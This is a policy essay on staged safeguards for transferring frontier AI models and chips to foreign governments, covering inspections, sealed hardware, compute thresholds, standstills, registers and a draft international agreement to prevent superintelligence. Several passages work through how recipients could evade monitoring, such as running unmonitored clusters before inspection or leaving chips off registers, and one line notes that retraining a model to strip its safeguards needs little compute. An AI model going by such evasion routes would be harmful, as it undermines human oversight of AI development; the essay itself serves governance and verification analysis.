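Suppose an allied government asks an American developer for its best model, to run on the government's own cluster of 20,000 H100s. The cluster would have a total processing performance of about 317 million, 26 times the level at which BIS restricts rentals to Chinese companies. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under five months. The request therefore involves two transfers: a finished model and the means to train another.

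The government could start using the hosted service at once, through vetted accounts for its ministries. Meanwhile it would declare the AI chips it already has and agree to inspections. The exporter would then deliver the first 5,000 chips. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with sales records, count the chips on site and check their location remotely. If the numbers matched, the next 5,000 would follow.

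The government could begin running a model on part of the cluster. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. One copy of the model therefore needs at least 13 chips, or perhaps 16 to leave memory for computation. The chips in the first delivery could run about 300 copies.

This also makes it practical to limit training by keeping the links between 128-chip groups slow, as Scher and Thiergart propose, since each group could run eight copies of the model. The exporter could agree to faster links once inspectors could check what the chips were computing. Until then, the government would own 20,000 chips that it could not use as one machine, and the contract should state this plainly.

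For now, the developer should keep its best model on the hosted service and not put it on the government's chips, even in encrypted form. It could offer the government an older model in sealed hardware, choosing one that would give the government little beyond what published models already offer if it were extracted. If the government could not send its data abroad, the developer could run the hosted service from a guarded data centre inside the country. The government could still seize the data centre, but it would have difficulty doing so secretly.

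If inspectors found 300 chips missing after the second delivery, the exporter would hold back the third, and the developer would withhold the next decryption key for the sealed model. The government would keep its hosted service, so the suppliers could respond firmly without shutting down its ministries. The government would also keep nearly 10,000 chips that nobody could easily take back, which is why the early deliveries should be small.

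Full custody could follow if the government's security reached an agreed level and the developer was willing to risk losing that particular model. OpenAI went straight to this step with its delivery to Los Alamos. Skipping the earlier stages is easier to defend when the recipient is a laboratory of the developer's own government, but it would set a poor precedent for transfers to foreign governments.

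### Thresholds that age

All these ladders depend on thresholds, and thresholds age. If training methods become g times more efficient each year, the operations needed to reach a given ability after t years fall to:

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

For example, if g is 3, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

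US officials, by contrast, seem to have expected their threshold to loosen over time. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that BIS would gradually raise the 10²⁶ threshold for model weights. BIS's rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. BIS set the limits on foreign computing power about twelve months behind what it thought the most advanced models would need.

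That would be reasonable if the aim were to keep rivals behind, since last year's model gives them little advantage. But it is a poor way to limit dangerous abilities, which remain dangerous after newer models surpass them. A government should decide which aim a threshold serves before deciding how to update it. Limits based on chip counts also become more permissive with each new generation of chips. By TPP, 1,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s are equivalent to about 3,400 H100s.

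A partial answer is to use computing power only to decide which models need testing, and to base the conditions for custody on the results. The threshold could then be low, since a developer that crossed it would only have to spend time and effort on a test. Regulators could review the threshold every six months and measure chips by performance instead of number. But testers can overlook abilities, and a model that passes today may become more dangerous as people build better tools around it, which is another reason to publish weights last.

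### Dependence on the supplier

A recipient may reach the second step and never be allowed to go further. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that models might become too capable for any safe form of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. A country that relied on a hosted service would then depend permanently on a foreign company and its government. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 makes this a realistic fear.

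Suppliers also have reasons to keep customers dependent. A developer earns more from a service than from a model it hands over once, and the draft chip rule showed that officials were tempted to add commercial demands to security conditions. Staging would be more credible if suppliers published the entry conditions, had to decide on applications by a deadline, and let an outside body hear appeals. They could also promise that sealed hardware would keep working for a fixed period unless both governments, or an agreed third party, approved a shutdown. This would weaken the supplier's power to recall the model, but without such a promise recipients might choose weights that nobody can recall.

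These measures would not remove the inequality. If the checks never become good enough, some governments will never receive the most dangerous models, and suppliers should admit that from the start. Recipients can still gain a lot from older models, local data centres and a share in running the checks.

### Undercutting by other suppliers

One supplier's caution achieves little if another gives away a similar capability. The Centre for Future Generations contrasts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic thought Opus 4 might create a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and an update of the model scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks in July 2025. The Centre acknowledges that general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than this comparison suggests. But the two developers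 applied different standards to models of roughly similar ability.

This objection is fairly weak for chips while Huawei's output remains small, but it is strong for model weights. Anyone who finds the conditions on American models too strict can already use capable open models from Chinese developers, and a developer that waits too long may lose its customers without preventing any harm.

Restrictions should therefore focus on what a model adds to those already public. Such restrictions stay useful for as long as the closed model has a lead. However, this approach gradually lets the least careful publisher set the standard for everyone else, as would have happened under the 2025 rule, which exempted models weaker than the best open one. Only common rules could prevent that. The Centre suggests that national AI safety institutes start by agreeing on tests and risk thresholds. An agreement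 between the United States and China on minimum tests before publication would cover most of the leading developers without requiring either country to give up open models altogether.

### Licensing publication and free speech

In the United States, a licence to publish weights could violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued over the requirement to get a licence first. SAN recounts that a federal judge ruled that code was speech. An appeals panel later found the restrictions on publishing unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The rehearing never finished because the government loosened the rules, so there was no final appellate ruling.

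Critics have already applied similar arguments to AI. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the June controls a "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. It objected that Anthropic needed official approval to operate what the newsletter considers an expressive system.

Model weights are harder to classify as speech than Bernstein's program. Researchers publish them partly to share results, and others learn from studying them. But nobody can read a trillion numbers as an argument, and most people download weights to run the model. According to SAN, courts have protected code only in narrow circumstances, when its expressive value outweighs its function. Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that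 any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

That is good advice even if the courts decide that weights are not speech. American courts generally expect licensing rules for speech to have narrow criteria, short deadlines and quick judicial review. A licensing system for weights could require a licence only for models that fail published safety criteria, approve applications automatically if officials miss the deadline, and make the government justify any refusal in court. These protections would also address much of the criticism of the June letter and the secret review framework.

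The objection applies much more to publication than to the earlier steps, where a supplier delivers a product to a particular customer under contract. The government's best argument for reviewing publication in advance is that punishing a developer afterwards cannot recover the weights. Judges might accept this for a model that gives serious help with biological weapons, but probably not for every model above a certain size. If they suspended the system while deciding the case, any weights that developers released in the meantime would stay public however they ruled.

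## Proposals to close the interval before rules take effect

Staged safeguards suit a supplier that can wait. Often, though, the transfer has already happened, or governments are still negotiating the rules that would govern it. Interim measures can then help by postponing further transfers, bringing forward the first checks, or limiting what a recipient can do before those checks begin.

### A standstill during negotiations

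A standstill is a promise not to transfer or expand AI capabilities further while talks continue. It removes the incentive to acquire more before signing, which governments have if they expect a treaty to cap each country at what it already has.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried a standstill in 1958, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons as talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb ever tested. A series of tests takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists were probably getting ready while their government was still observing the pause.

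An AI standstill would have the same weakness, because a company could stop training large models and still collect chips and improve its methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft agreement therefore also restricts research, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

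No AI standstill is close. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the dialogue to produce at most a way for each government to notify the other of dangerous incidents. That could be valuable in a crisis, but neither government would learn from it how many chips the other has.

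### Registers and baseline declarations

A register of transfers should include those already under way, as China's interim register does. Otherwise companies can sign contracts just before a rule starts and deliver for months afterwards. The seller and the buyer could both honestly leave out chips in transit, because the seller no longer has them and the buyer doesn't have them yet. The simplest solution is to make the seller responsible for reporting them until the buyer confirms delivery.

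Baseline declarations are older than nuclear safeguards. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, governments listed their largest warships and promised to notify one another when they replaced one. A few racks of chips are much easier to leave off such a list unnoticed than a battleship is.

Inspectors should arrive soon after the declaration, while records are fresh. North Korea's declaration came almost five years late, and inspectors never established the full history of its nuclear program. For AI, Scher and Thiergart suggest locating chips at one point in time and then keeping them under observation.

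Owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to declare them if doing so could lead to prosecution or confiscation. An amnesty would probably produce a more complete baseline, although it would reward people who broke the rules. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy chips, including broken ones that someone might repair, or subsidise electricity for owners who move theirs to monitored sites.

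### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

Countries can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before enough of them have ratified it for it to take effect. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating countries agree in some other way. A country can normally stop applying the treaty provisionally by telling the others that it does not intend to join.

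Iran has also twice applied the Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access, without ratifying it. It signed the protocol in December 2003 and promised to follow it until ratification, but stopped in February 2006 after the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016, then stopped again in February 2021. Inspectors gained several years of better access but lost it each time relations broke down, when they needed it most.

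An AI treaty could apply its articles on declarations and inspections from the day of signature and delay its limits on training. Governments might accept this more easily because it would not yet stop anyone from developing AI. Some would still need new laws before they could require private companies to admit foreign inspectors.

### Monitoring before there is a treaty

Governments can also build a monitoring system before a treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 specific countries have ratified it. Eight had not done so when Baker wrote in 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. Yet the treaty's network of about 300 sensor stations already detects acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests, which analysts use to locate the explosions.

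Baker found no known major failure of this network. But inspectors can't visit a suspected test site under the treaty until it enters into force. Countries have therefore had long-distance detection for decades without the inspections meant to resolve doubtful cases.

AI produces no signal as distinctive as a nuclear explosion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control depends on physical measurements that experts can independently validate, and that no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. This is a strong objection to monitoring what models might do, but a weaker one to locating large numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult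 to find.

Governments could start collecting satellite images, electricity data and sales records now, and practise inspections at data centres whose owners volunteer. They could also start interviews and whistleblower programmes early, since Baker and colleagues think these need relatively little preparation. Governments could add technical devices as the devices improve.

Starting with an incomplete system has worked before. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones. But early nuclear safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. A partial AI monitoring system could do harm if governments treated a lack of detections as proof that nothing was hidden.

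Until an international inspectorate is ready, suppliers could do some of the monitoring, as the United States did before the IAEA took over its bilateral safeguards. A chipmaker could run location checks and keep its records in a form inspectors could later use. Foreign customers might suspect the supplier of spying for its own government, so the sales contract should set a date or condition for handing the work over to the inspectorate. Norway's agreement with Israel allowed a handover to the IAEA but did not require one, and it never happened.

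### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed proposal for the interval around an AI treaty's start. They believe that superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks, could cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are far stricter than most governments would now consider, but enforcing even a mild treaty would require locating the same AI chips.

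| Time | What the draft and its appendix call for |
|---|---|
| Before entry into force | Governments track clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, train inspectors and prepare secure sites |
| Day 1 | Monitoring begins at clusters above 10,000 |
| Day 10 | Monitoring covers clusters above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Monitoring covers clusters above 100 |
| Day 120 | Governments have registered all clusters above 16 and moved them to declared sites |
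| Every 90 days | Governments update their registers |
| 14 days before a transfer | Governments notify the coalition's technical body, which must approve it |

For other types of chip, the draft uses the equivalent computing power.

The monitoring deadline for each group of larger clusters falls just before the smallest cluster in that group could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take 11.7 days to reach it, and the deadline for clusters above that size is Day 10. For 100 chips, the figures are 117 days and Day 100. But a larger cluster in the same group could reach the limit well before its deadline. One with 9,000 chips would need about 1.3 days and could go unmonitored until Day 10. Preventing this depends largely on the preparations before Day 1, which are voluntary.

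The draft also contradicts itself about small clusters. Its main text requires governments to register every cluster above 16 H100s within 120 days, but its appendix allows up to two years to find those with 16 to 100. The longer deadline is more realistic, and the shorter one would probably put many honest governments in breach of the treaty.

Once chips are at declared sites, governments would accept continuous checks on their use. These could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and re-runs of some declared work. Any training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

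The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of a decision by the coalition's Executive Council. But the council decides by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so it has a serious flaw: either could block an inspection on its own territory. The IAEA's board can at least declare access essential over a country's objection. The draft partly compensates by giving both governments all the information the technical body collects and letting each investigate independently.

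Its best idea is to stop an activity until it can be monitored. If the technical body can't adequately verify how chips are being used, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. If nobody can track a chip factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips until someone can. Under most existing rules, the activity would continue unmonitored.

This would be expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would have cost roughly $3 billion, and idle chips lose value quickly. They also think secure remote monitoring may take another two to five years to develop, so many sites would need resident inspectors in the meantime. The expense gives owners an incentive both to help develop better checks and to press the technical body to approve inadequate ones.

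### 100,000 chips before the first inspection

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days:

time = 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

They would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in about seven hours, so even a short delay in monitoring a cluster of this size can matter a great deal. How much the recipient could do unobserved depends on whether inspection comes before or after delivery.

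| When the 100,000 chips arrive | Unmonitored days of use | Possible operations |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days before the first inspection | 120 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days before it | 30 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| With the inspectors, who need 14 days to set up monitoring | 14 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| With the inspectors, but switched off until monitoring works | 0 | 0 |
| After the first inspection, once monitoring works | 0 | 0 |

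The first two rows assume that the chips run from the day they arrive and that monitoring works from the first inspection. Installing a cluster takes time, which would lower the figures. They would be higher if the first inspection only counted the chips, because inspectors would still not know what the chips were computing.

The last two rows have the same exposure, but a supplier that delivers after the check works can keep the chips if the recipient refuses inspection. If the chips are already in the country, the recipient can expel the inspectors and switch the chips on, much as North Korea cut the IAEA's seals in 2002. Delivering first and keeping the chips switched off is still useful, since builders can finish the data centre while inspectors install their equipment. This approach is safest with small deliveries.

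### Rules for items already delivered

Some rules also cover items that recipients already have, as the US rule on installed chips does. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare existing production facilities as well as new ones. Countries have declared 97 facilities, and inspectors have verified that most were destroyed, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft would cover every existing cluster above its size limit, including those that companies bought legally years earlier.

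Persuading owners to comply is difficult when the supplier has nothing left to deliver. The draft would allow only members of the coalition to buy AI chips or operate large clusters. This would be a strong incentive for a country that depends on imported chips, but a weaker one for China, which makes some of its own. Owners would also want compensation, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

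As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop the development of superintelligence. It treats this threat as essential to deterrence. But the register would also be a list of targets. The draft acknowledges that gathering chips in fewer places makes them easier to disable. A government that doubted its rivals' intentions would have good reason to leave something off the register.

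### Sharing safeguard technology with rivals

Gaps would close sooner if rivals could use the same monitoring technology, but sharing it may reveal secrets. The United States faced this problem with coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It told the Soviet Union about the locks in the early 1960s but declined to share such technology with China in the 1990s.

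*Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares American decisions about nuclear safety and security assistance to the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology affects these decisions, as do political relations. A country can share a simple safeguard by explaining the idea, but a complex one requires experts to work closely together and pass on practical knowledge. This is harder when there is little trust, and harder to do without revealing something about the weapons.

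By this reasoning, timing checks on chip location are a good place to start. An American company could publish the method, and China could run its own servers and compare the results, without either side learning much about the other's chips. Protected chip memory would be harder to share. To convince Chinese experts that it works, Nvidia might have to show them detailed designs and known weaknesses, which could help them copy the chip or attack it. Baker and colleagues suggest developing open-source security designs for chips, which would reduce the problem.

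Inspectors may also see models, data or code. The draft would prohibit them from taking storage devices out of a training site and would allow more automated checks at sensitive facilities. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which suggests that governments will disclose a lot if an agreement is valuable enough. The comparison is limited because someone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas knowing a base's location isn't enough to reproduce its missiles.

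Sharing a detector also lets a rival practise evading it. Governments can limit this risk by keeping their own intelligence methods separate, as the draft allows, but then they could not show a sceptical third country all the evidence behind an accusation.

### Who gains from a pause

Standstills tend to favour whoever is ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When the two governments discussed AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation soon turned to US export controls. Its suspicion was understandable, because a freeze on chip exports would leave China dependent on a domestic industry that makes only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

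A common ceiling would be fairer than a freeze. The draft sets its limit on new training below what leading developers in both countries have already used, which answers part of China's objection but creates one for Washington. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the draft's drawbacks, and they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A verified pause by both countries would address that fear, but the leader would keep its chips, experienced staff and unpublished methods, and could use them as soon as the pause ended.

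### Temporary measures that last

Interim measures can also become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it 47 years later. The agreement was fairly successful, so permanence is not always a failure, but it is more worrying for emergency restrictions that officials introduce without much scrutiny. China's interim register, for example, has no fixed end date.

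An expiry date on emergency changes prevents one official from making lasting policy. In the draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Governments could still renew a measure out of habit. Expiry would also be a poor rule for monitoring, because one government could reopen the gap by withholding its consent. A better design would let emergency restrictions expire but keep the duty to maintain records until a permanent system takes over.

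### Weights that are already out

None of these measures can recover copied weights. The draft would not stop people from using the open models they already have, but is meant to limit further training of older models to 10²³ operations. However, it does not require clusters of 16 H100s or fewer to be registered. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about 73 days using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, and retraining a model to ignore its safeguards can take far less computing.

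A pause on publishing new model weights could prevent further releases while governments agree on tests, and it would be easy to monitor because anyone can see when weights are published. It would not stop theft or secret sales, and a single capable developer outside the agreement could still publish a similar model.
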